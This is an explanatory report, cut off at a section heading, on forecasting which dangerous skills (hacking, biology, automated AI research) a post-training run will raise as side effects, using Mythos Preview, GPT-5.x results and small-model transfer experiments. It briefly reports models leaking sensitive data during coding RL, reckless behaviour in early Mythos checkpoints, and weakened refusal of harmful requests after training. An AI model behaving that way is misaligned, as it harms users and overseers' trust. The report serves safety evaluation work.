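# Forecasting hazardous side-effect capabilities before post-training an AI model in a domain

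## What exactly would a developer be trying to forecast?

Companies train large AI models in stages. The later stages target particular kinds of work, such as writing software, but often improve other skills too. A skill that improves without being a target of the training is a side-effect capability. Many side effects are welcome, but some are dangerous. For example, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has hacking skills that its developer, Anthropic, "did not explicitly train". A developer forecasting hazardous side effects would estimate, before the training starts, which dangerous skills the training will improve and by how much.

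A developer can also wait and test the finished model, but by then the developer has used the computation, and the model may already have posed some of the risk. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that some dangerous skills could cause harm before release, for instance if thieves took the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) during training.

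### Initial training and post-training

Developers begin by pre-training a model on text, and often on images and audio too. They feed it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field. This produces a base model, which contains broad information but isn't specialised for any task. Post-training then adapts the base model to particular work, using less computation than pre-training. Since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from larger models alone.

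In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the model is adjusted toward those that scored well. The scores can come from people's preferences, but for mathematics and code they usually come from an automatic check, a setup called RL with verifiable rewards. All major general-purpose models now go through RL to improve their reasoning, according to the news site Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

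Developers often use both methods in turn. The developers of Mellum 2, a 2026 language model, used SFT and then RL. For RL, they used only prompts whose answers a program could check (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). They therefore didn't need to train a separate judge model, whose errors might have overwhelmed the training signal.

RL tasks come in training environments. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings those actions affect. A coding environment might hold a copy of a software project with a bug in it. The task is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the project's unit tests, which are small automatic checks that parts of a program do what they should. The reward can be as simple as the fraction of tests the program passes, as in *ExecVerify*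 (2026), a paper on training models to write code.

Much of this RL compares several attempts by the model at the same task. If some succeed and others fail, the training favours whatever the successful attempts did. If they all fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare. Several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to therefore wanted tasks that the model could already solve about 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

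Coding suits this method well because a machine can check the results quickly and in bulk. Coding and mathematics were the first domains for RL environments, and coding remains a major source of demand because the market for coding tools is so large. A developer can also save successful attempts from these environments and use them as worked examples for SFT. Interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and by one estimate the computation during training costs about another $2,400 per task. Because of this expense, a developer chooses its target domain (the kind of work it will train on) deliberately and in advance, so a forecast at that point is conceivable.

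### Hazardous capabilities and their scores

A hazardous capability is a skill that could enable severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's members focus mainly on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, on automated cyberattacks, and on AI research that a model carries out by itself. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that automated research could speed up AI progress until human evaluators struggle to keep up.

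Some developers have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of hazardous capability at which their rules call for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical backgrounds create and deploy one of these weapons.

The forecasting problem here concerns a model's skills, meaning what it can do when someone directs it well. Training can also change a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do with the skills it has. One experiment in *The Missing Half* (2026) tested whether a model leaked sensitive data during coding RL, and risky behaviour grew more common once the researchers added a reward for following instructions.

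To forecast a skill, a developer needs a number for it. Testers usually set the model a collection of problems and count the ones it solves, and the count depends on how many tries they allow. Pass@N is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in N attempts. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, it fails all N tries with probability (1 − p)^N. Its chance of at least one success is therefore

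1 − (1 − p)^N,

the formula that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives for a single problem. With p at 2%, one try succeeds 2% of the time, while 64 tries produce at least one success about 73% of the time. The measure is at its most trustworthy in coding, where unit tests can confirm that a solution works, as *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) points out.

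The choice of N, the number of attempts allowed, can reverse a result. Suppose, hypothetically, that a test has two problems and a model solves the first on 30% of tries and the second on 5%. Its Pass@1 is 17.5% and its Pass@64 is about 98%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, Pass@1 rises to 45% but Pass@64 falls to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that the two measures can diverge in this way and recommends reporting the whole curve from 1 to 256 attempts.

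A rise in Pass@1 is also ambiguous by itself. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, observe that a model going from 30% to 60% may have learned to solve new problems, or may only have become more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. Before forecasting anything, a developer has to choose the number of attempts, N, that fits the hazard. A high N is appropriate for an intruder who can try a thousand times unnoticed and see at once when an attempt has worked. An N closer to 1 is appropriate for someone who follows a model's advice on a laboratory procedure and has no quick way to tell good advice from bad.

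### The effect of choosing one domain

Suppose a developer has a base model and an amount of computation C, and is thinking of spending it on domain d. The quantity to forecast is the hazardous-skill score after spending C on d, minus the score after spending C on the best alternative:

side effect of choosing d = S(d, C) − S(a, C)

S is the expected score on a test of a hazardous skill, and a is whatever the developer would otherwise have done with the same computation, such as training on office work or mathematics.

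The more obvious measure is the score after training minus the score before, but this includes gains that the alternative run would also have produced. Suppose the base model solves 20% of the problems on a hacking test, and would solve 35% after a coding run or 30% after an equally large run on office work. The coding run would raise the score by 15 percentage points, but the office work would raise it by 10, so choosing coding over office work adds only 5. The two measures agree only if the alternative leaves the score unchanged, as it would if the developer left its chips idle.

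Training on something else can raise a model's hacking score partly because RL can bring out abilities the model already has, almost regardless of what the reward teaches. Some of the evidence comes from experiments with random rewards, in which an attempt's score is unrelated to whether it was right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes the best-known case, in which random rewards improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, by 21.4 points on a standard test. Correct rewards improved it by 29.1 points. Someone who saw only the scores before and after training with random rewards might have concluded that the reward had taught the model mathematics.

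In the same line of work, however, Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on a newer mathematics contest. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some suspect a feature of the training algorithm that strengthens existing habits, some think the models that improved had seen the test questions in pretraining, and others attribute the result to the base model's general strength. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many such surprising results appear only where the base model already has a high Pass@N on the task.

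Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, got large gains from OLMo 2 at some points in its development and in some runs. In one experiment they replaced every mathematics question with random fragments of text, kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, and assigned rewards at random. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, no run rose above 23%. The model could hardly have learned mathematics from such material, so it must already have had much of the skill. These are small models, and none of the tests measured hazardous skills. But if hazardous skills behave similarly, a base model with latent hacking ability could improve under many kinds of RL, and a developer who compared it before and after training on coding data would wrongly attribute the whole improvement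 to that data.

The definition uses an expected score because results varied widely between runs in the same experiments. In one set of 16 runs with random rewards, Mao and colleagues found an average gain of 4.5 points, but the best run climbed from 13.5% to 80%. Correct rewards may well give steadier results, but a single run is still only one of a range of possible outcomes, so a forecast should give that range as well as the expected score.

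Measuring the side effect properly takes at least two trained models that differ in one respect. Zhai and colleagues, for example, trained one copy of a base model with SFT and another with RL on the same 200 problems, then gave all three models 64 attempts at each test question. On 100 questions that required two linked searches, the base model solved 77 at least once, the RL copy 81 and the SFT copy 73. The gaps are small, but a difference in subject matter cannot explain them because both copies trained on the same problems. To measure side effects, a developer would instead vary the domain and keep the training method and amount of computation fixed.

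"Before the run" here means before a post-training run, when the base model already exists and may have been through earlier rounds of post-training. Barnett and Thiergart stress that people can interact with an existing model directly but can only infer what a future one will do. The developer can measure the base model's hazardous skills today but has to infer both terms of the formula, S(d, C) and S(a, C).

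A model's score before post-training can be a weak guide to its capabilities afterward. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that benchmarks may not be very informative about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues describe two checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in its training) that each scored 3.5% on arithmetic problems. The same reinforcement learning, with correct rewards, raised one to 8.5% in its best run and the other to 55%.

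### Three forecasts that people confuse

The question "Will this training make the model dangerous?" can mean at least three things, and a developer may be able to answer it in one sense but not in the others.

A developer might be trying to forecast **whether the next model will be more dangerous at all**. This forecast covers every change between models, including the size of the base model and better training methods, without having to identify which change was responsible. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers already making rough judgements of this kind. Research and assessment teams flag planned runs, including post-training runs, that look likely to produce a jump in capabilities, based on signs such as the planned amount of computation and any major improvement in method. Broad progress is also fairly regular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research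 on the inner workings of models, notes that developers can predict a model's overall loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, before training begins. But individual capabilities sometimes change abruptly, and extrapolation then fails.

Or it can mean **whether this domain will raise a hazard more than another domain would**, which is the quantity defined above. A developer needs this answer to choose between training plans. Some errors cancel in the comparison. If a hacking test understates the skill of both possible models by about the same amount, the measured difference between them will still be about right. But neither model exists yet, and the developer will probably build only one of them at full scale.

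Finally, it can mean **whether the model will cross a capability threshold**. In the invented example, training on coding raised the hacking score to 35% and training on office work raised it to 30%. If the threshold is 25%, both runs cross it, so the choice of domain doesn't change which safeguards are required. If the threshold is 33%, only the coding run crosses it. If it is 50%, neither run does, though both make the model more dangerous.

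A threshold forecast depends on the level of the skill, so errors in the test no longer cancel. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. On one security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first solved 5% of the problems of one type. Other researchers then put better software around the same model, and it solved 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. A developer could predict the effect of a coding run to within a point and still be wrong about whether the model will cross the threshold.

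## Have frontier models gained hazardous skills that nobody trained for?

The best-documented candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept from general release, largely because of its hacking skills. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source projects access so that they could repair their own software. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the model for Anthropic, write that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", so work meant to improve the model's programming may also have made it much better at hacking.

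### The size of the jump

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is something that uses it, for instance to run the attacker's own code. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model at the time, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

In one test, Anthropic had its models try to write working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, all of which were fixed in Firefox 148. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the test as 250 attempts, five from each of 50 starting points, which would put that model's success rate at about 72%.

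Almost all of the 181 successful attempts used the same two flaws. The test target also lacked the sandbox that confines malicious code in a real browser, along with other layers of defence. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. In all, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

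Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a collection used for finding bugs automatically. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into the software and graded the worst crash the model could cause.

| Severity of the crash | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (a basic crash) | 150 to 175 | 595 in tiers 1 and 2 together |
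| Tier 2 | About 100 | (included above) |
| Tier 3 | 1 | A handful in tiers 3 and 4 together |
| Tier 4 | 0 | (included above) |
| Tier 5 (complete control of the program's execution) | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused roughly twice as many mild crashes as either older model. It also reached the most severe tier ten times, all on fully patched software, while neither older model reached it at all.

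The researchers also had the model search real software for unreported flaws, which it could not have memorized from its training data. It produced thousands of reports that it rated as high or critical severity. Security contractors checked 198 of its reports by hand, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

### Finding flaws versus exploiting them

Outside researchers agree that Mythos Preview got much better at exploiting flaws, but are less sure that it got much better at finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit development, and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

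No comparable set of tests exists for discovering vulnerabilities, because the available ones are too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so much more searching was going on. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as many attempts.

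Further evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, it found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found issues any better than earlier tools.

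Neither case is conclusive, because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it among thousands of files, and curl may have had few serious flaws left. The OSS-Fuzz counts suggest the opposite, since Mythos Preview caused about twice as many mild crashes in the same number of runs. But that test doesn't separate finding flaws from exploiting them, and it doesn't hold the cost of a run fixed. Epoch AI judged that the clearest practical gains in discovery were fewer false alarms and better assessment of which flaws were serious. Both gains may come partly from better exploitation, because a model that can build a working exploit can check that a suspected flaw is real.

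Exploitation also worried Anthropic. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the ability to exploit bugs a "step-change" and one of the main reasons for the restricted release. A developer who had tracked only the ability to find bugs would have had little warning of this change.

A gap between identifying vulnerabilities and exploiting them appeared again in July 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. It was better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at identifying vulnerabilities, but remained substantially behind Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at exploiting them. "Cyber capability" is therefore too broad to forecast as a single skill, because a general improvement may raise one part of it much more than another.

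### Biology, chemistry and AI research

If broad improvements in reasoning and autonomy produced the hacking skills, they might have increased other hazardous capabilities too. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for several of these and reported scores for Opus 4.6 on many of the same tests.

| Hazard | Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
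| Cyber | Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Biology | Virology questions that include images | 48.3% | 57.4% |
| Biology | Two long virology tasks | 0.79 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Biology | Average critical errors, out of 18, in protocols written by people using the model | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| AI research | Average speed-up of model-training code | 34 times | 52 times |
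| AI research | Complex tests passed by a compiler the model wrote | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| AI research | Key insights rediscovered from an unpublished project | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Almost every score rose, but by very different amounts. Percentage-point gains are hard to compare when the tests start from different scores, so this comparison uses the share of remaining failures that the newer model eliminated. That share was about half on CyberGym, a third on the compiler test, and a little under a fifth on the virology questions. No other change in the table resembles the one on the Firefox test, where Opus 4.6 almost always failed and Mythos Preview usually succeeded.

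Other biology results were mixed. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the safety screening at gene-synthesis companies. More than a dozen experts also tested how much the model could help with biological threats and rated it from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts praised how quickly it pulled published work together, but found it overconfident, prone to over-complicated plans and poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones. In a separate trial, ten biologists used the model to draft plans for a catastrophic scenario, and graders judged the results to be similar to those from earlier models.

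The protocol trial seems to show a clearer gain, but the groups were small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and 10 using Opus 4.6. People in an earlier trial with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, although they had four days instead of three. A difference of about one error between groups may therefore mean little. For chemistry, Anthropic relied on the qualitative findings of two experts, which resembled those of the biologists, so there is no score to compare with the others.

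Gains in AI research were substantial but more even. Test results also depended on the software around the model. On a task that involved speeding up low-level code for AI chips, Mythos Preview's best result was a 399-fold improvement, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 had reached 427-fold with an experimental setup. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

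Some of the difference between hazards probably comes from the tests. A model that already scores 0.91 on a virology task has little room to improve, while Opus 4.6 started near zero on Firefox exploits. But hacking may also benefit more from better coding, because a model can run a program, see whether it crashes and try again, as it does when it fixes an ordinary bug. It can't do the same with a laboratory plan, where success depends on physical work and on judging which approaches are workable. If this is right, a developer who knows that a training run will produce a generally stronger model still knows rather little about which hazards will rise most.

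### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Anthropic's statement is about what the company set out to teach, but forecasters need to know what caused the improvement. At least four explanations fit the statement equally well.

The model may have learned much of its hacking from its initial training data. According to Anthropic, this included public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The internet contains a lot of writing about computer security, and when Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. The model could not have remembered answers for the previously unknown flaws, but it could have remembered the methods it used on them. The researchers describe its basic techniques as well understood, even where the flaws and the combinations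 were new.

Another possibility is that the post-training included tasks close to security work. Fixing a bug often means tracing how bad input makes a program misbehave, which is also part of building an exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute better patching and better exploiting to the same improvements. Ordinary bug-fixing tasks could easily include security bugs even if nobody chose them for that reason. Anthropic describes the post-training only in general terms, as substantial and aimed at producing an assistant with the right values, so an outsider cannot tell how many such tasks it contained.

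The base model may also have been stronger to begin with. Anthropic found that its models' overall capabilities had been improving faster before Mythos Preview. It traced the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers, but did not publish the details. If the advances made the base model better at everything, the hacking skill might have appeared after almost any substantial post-training, and a developer choosing between training on coding and office work would gain little by avoiding coding. If the advances lay in how Anthropic trained the model to write software, avoiding coding might have made a large difference.

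Finally, the model may have done better by using more computation on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, both with a limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). A larger token allowance can't explain that gap, although a token may take more computation in one model than in another. Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it reached the limit, so any score depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows.

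AISI could match the token limits because it controlled the test. Only a developer can control training in the same way, by building two versions of a model that differ in one part of their training. Anthropic's comparisons of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 don't isolate the effect of any one part, because the models differ in many ways.

Anthropic came closer to such an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, released about a week after Mythos Preview. During training, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning that it tried to hold back hacking while other skills improved. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, but also less capable in general. The announcement gives no score for a version trained without these efforts, which would have helped show how far a developer can separate hacking from ordinary coding.

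### Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. The earlier one took over the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts but never completed AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which targets industrial control equipment. A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the company network and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower.

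These samples are small. If the two checkpoints were equally skilled, luck alone would still produce a gap as large as 3 against 6 on the company network, in the newer one's favour, nearly one time in five. But the April checkpoint, which Project Glasswing participants received, also scored well ahead of the early one on Epoch AI's wider collection of tests. The difference between checkpoints explains some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview. People who thought it was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were often looking at results from the early checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5.

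AISI does not explain what changed between the two checkpoints, but the most likely answer is more post-training. Anthropic gave its staff access to a first version on 24 February, and it describes later training that reduced the reckless behaviour of early versions. That training, or other training alongside it, may also have improved the model's hacking. If so, AISI's comparison is the closest thing to a public before-and-after measurement of post-training on Mythos Preview. But people outside Anthropic don't know what the training contained, so they can't say whether coding tasks were responsible.

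Anthropic writes that "early indications" during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. The company was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. This warning came after training had begun, and it was about general capabilities rather than exploit development. A developer who treated the early checkpoint's cyber scores as final would have underestimated the model it gave to partners.

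### GPT-5.5 and models with deliberate cyber training

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has shown similar skills, so they may not be peculiar to one company. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level hacking puzzles, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. According to The Decoder, AISI sees the result as part of a wider trend in which such skills emerge as a by-product of gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

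We would expect similar results from the two companies if that explanation were right, but also if both had trained on security tasks, intentionally or not. AISI's tests measure what a finished model can do, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, February 2026) described that model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". If OpenAI kept any of this training for later models, GPT-5.5's security skill was partly intended. That possibility makes its scores weaker evidence of a side effect than Mythos Preview's.

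OpenAI's figures for three related models offer a rough look at the two kinds of training. GPT-5.2 is the general model, GPT-5.2-Codex is a version of it optimised further for coding, and GPT-5.3-Codex is the next model, which was trained directly on vulnerabilities. OpenAI tested all three at the same reasoning setting on two coding tests (SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0) and on "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the model has to retrieve hidden text.

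| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Capture the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.6% | 62.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 56.4% | 64.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56.8% | 77.3% | 77.6% |

The extra coding work in GPT-5.2-Codex raised the two coding scores by only a point or two and left the hacking score unchanged. GPT-5.3-Codex then gained ten points at hacking. Its vulnerability training could have helped with the hacking puzzles, but so could its improvement at working on a computer's command line, which Terminal-Bench measured at 13 points.

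GPT-5.2-Codex may have improved at cybersecurity despite its flat result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) promoted the model as having "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities", so other tests may have shown a gain. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI usually scores these challenges by Pass@12, which can hide a gain in reliability. Still, these figures are a reason not to assume that every round of coding training visibly improves hacking skill. Controlled experiments on training agents can test the link more directly.

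Anthropic continued to describe cyber skill as a by-product in several later models. In June 2026, it wrote that any cyber skill in Claude Sonnet 5 "likely emerges from its general capabilities". In July, it used similar words for Opus 5, which it said it had not specifically trained for cyber tasks. The word "likely" suggests that Anthropic inferred the cause instead of measuring it. A model can also improve at coding without coming close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off, was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests but still substantially behind Mythos Preview.

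By September 2026 the most dangerous models had become more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new exploits for them without a human directing each step. The rating depends on what the model can do, regardless of how it learned to do it, so the rating alone cannot show how much of the skill OpenAI intended. After GPT-5.3-Codex, we can't assume that a high cyber score from an OpenAI model is a side effect.

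## When RL on mathematics or code changes other skills, what decides the direction?

Researchers can train a small open model on one subject and then test it on others, a controlled experiment that outsiders cannot run on frontier models. Most of these experiments use problems that a model answers in a single response, such as a contest mathematics question or a short program.

RL on mathematics improved coding in some experiments and damaged it in others. The direction seems to depend on the combination of base model, training problems and out-of-domain test. So far, researchers have explained it after training rather than predicted it.

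### Training on one subject at a time

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that RL on mathematics improved a model's scores on all eight tests outside mathematics. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems for 140 steps. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, rose from 29.7% to 40.6%. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, its score rose from 42.6% to 57.7%.

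Another copy of the model learned through SFT on worked solutions to the same problems. It did nearly as well on most of the mathematics tests, but its LiveCodeBench score fell to 21.9%, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. In a comparison of 15 other models, all nine SFT models also showed negative transfer to tests that need little reasoning, while five of the six RL models showed positive transfer.

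Some of the RL gains may only reflect how the model writes its answers. Huan and colleagues' model rose from 10.7% to 65.4% on ACPBench, a test of planning. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same model before RL. A base model can reach the right answer but not write it in the form the grader expects, and RL on almost any subject might fix that. In the 2026 experiment, a similar mathematics run raised the ACPBench score by 12 points, compared with 55 in the earlier one. Scores for following instructions and for spotting false statements fell by about 7 points each, whereas they had risen slightly in the earlier experiment.

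Answer format also makes one report of harm harder to interpret. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 mathematics problems, going through the set 12 times. The model's average on logic puzzles rose from 9% to 24%, while its average on coding fell from 67% to 61%. The coding average combines HumanEval, where the score rose from 70% to 82%, and MBPP, where it fell from 65% to 39%. Both tests ask for short Python programs, so a general loss of programming skill probably doesn't explain the drop. The MBPP prompts included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts had none, so the training may have changed how the model responds to examples.

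The choice of mathematics problems mattered too. When the researchers trained the same base model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, its HumanEval score fell to 24%.

They also trained in the other direction, on 12,000 coding problems. One run started from the base model and the other from its instruction-tuned version, which had already had post-training to answer users' requests. The scores after 240 steps were:

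| Test | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 56.4% to 50.8% | 69.0% to 72.0% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 10.0% to 6.7% | 13.3% to 16.7% |
| Countdown | 1.1% to 0.0% | 24.4% to 22.6% |
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 17.9% to 13.9% | 10.1% to 17.6% |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 0.3% to 31.2% | 31.5% to 32.1% |

Code training lowered four of the base model's five scores and raised four of the instruction-tuned model's five. The AIME changes amount to one question each. Li and colleagues examined the base model's answers and attributed the losses partly to format. After training on rigidly structured coding tasks, the model often gave answers that the grader could not extract. The base model's large gain on Zebra puzzles may have a similar cause, since its score rose from almost zero to the instruction-tuned model's starting score.

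Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found almost no transfer from mathematics to other skills in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and repeated each set-up three times. The models improved on mathematics tests they had not trained on, but their coding and science scores barely changed. The larger models got worse at Zebra puzzles, especially those with 14 billion parameters.

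By contrast, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found that coding improved readily when models trained on other domains, as did mathematics and science. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains at a time. Logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output improved mainly when the model trained on them directly.

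The researchers suspect that RL had more to bring out in mathematics, code and science because the base models had seen far more of them in their initial training, but they did not measure that exposure. If they are right, the hazardous skills most likely to improve as a side effect are those the initial training covered well, which could include hacking. Even in mathematics, code and science, though, scores rose much less on harder tests than on easy ones.

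Tan and colleagues took their problems from the collection built by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, and both groups used Qwen2.5 models and the same RL algorithm, so the problem source, model family and algorithm can't easily explain why one group saw transfer to coding and the other hardly any. One difference is that Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested each model every ten steps and kept the checkpoint with the best average across all tests, which makes finding gains more likely.

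The difficulty of the training problems may also matter. In a separate comparison, Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard problems. The second copy scored higher on mathematics but lower on the coding benchmark HumanEval, at 73.1% against 82.3% for the first. Its HumanEval accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 steps, so a developer who checked it earlier could have missed the decline.

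Mathematics and code can also help each other. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that training Qwen3-14B on mathematics raised its LiveCodeBench score from 29.4% to 35.3%. When they added 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems, the model scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% after training on mathematics alone. Both runs used the same number of attempts, so the mixed run included less mathematics practice. Training on code alone might not have had the same effect.

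### Two models trained on the same mathematics

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also gave the 48,000 mathematics problems to a model from another company, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both models trained for 200 steps with the same settings. Of the 14 tests outside mathematics, the two models moved in opposite directions on eight. On six of those eight, both scores changed by more than two points:

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
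|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% to 23.6% | 24.4% to 21.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4% to 47.3% | 38.1% to 35.9% |
| Science (general science knowledge) | 42.2% to 46.4% | 36.7% to 32.5% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% to 66.1% | 69.3% to 65.0% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0% to 63.5% | 76.5% to 68.1% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% to 22.7% | 43.3% to 52.6% |

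A developer who measured transfer on Qwen and used the result to predict Gemma's would have got the sign wrong in every row of the table. Both models did improve on LiveCodeBench, though Gemma gained only 0.3 points. Both also got worse on two tests of whether a model correctly refuses harmful requests, a change in disposition that a forecast of skills would miss.

The two models differed in more than family. Gemma-3-12B-IT is instruction-tuned and Qwen3-14B-Base is not, and Li and colleagues found that instruction tuning can reverse the effect of code training. Qwen also learned much more mathematics from the run, gaining 12 points on MATH500 to Gemma's 2. The two models finished with similar planning and programming scores, so Qwen may partly have been catching up on abilities that Gemma's earlier post-training had already brought out. The comparison also gives only one set of scores for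 each trained model, and Mao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards showed that repeated runs can vary widely.

A lower score doesn't always mean that the model has lost a skill. When a ToolUse question asks for five facts about axolotls, the untrained Qwen makes a single correct request to the right tool. The trained model makes the same request, but then generates the rest of the conversation itself and repeats the call, so the grader marks it wrong. Someone could recover the skill with software that stops the model after the first call, so a lower score on a test of hazardous skills doesn't prove that the model is safe.

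### How RL could change a model's choice of strategy

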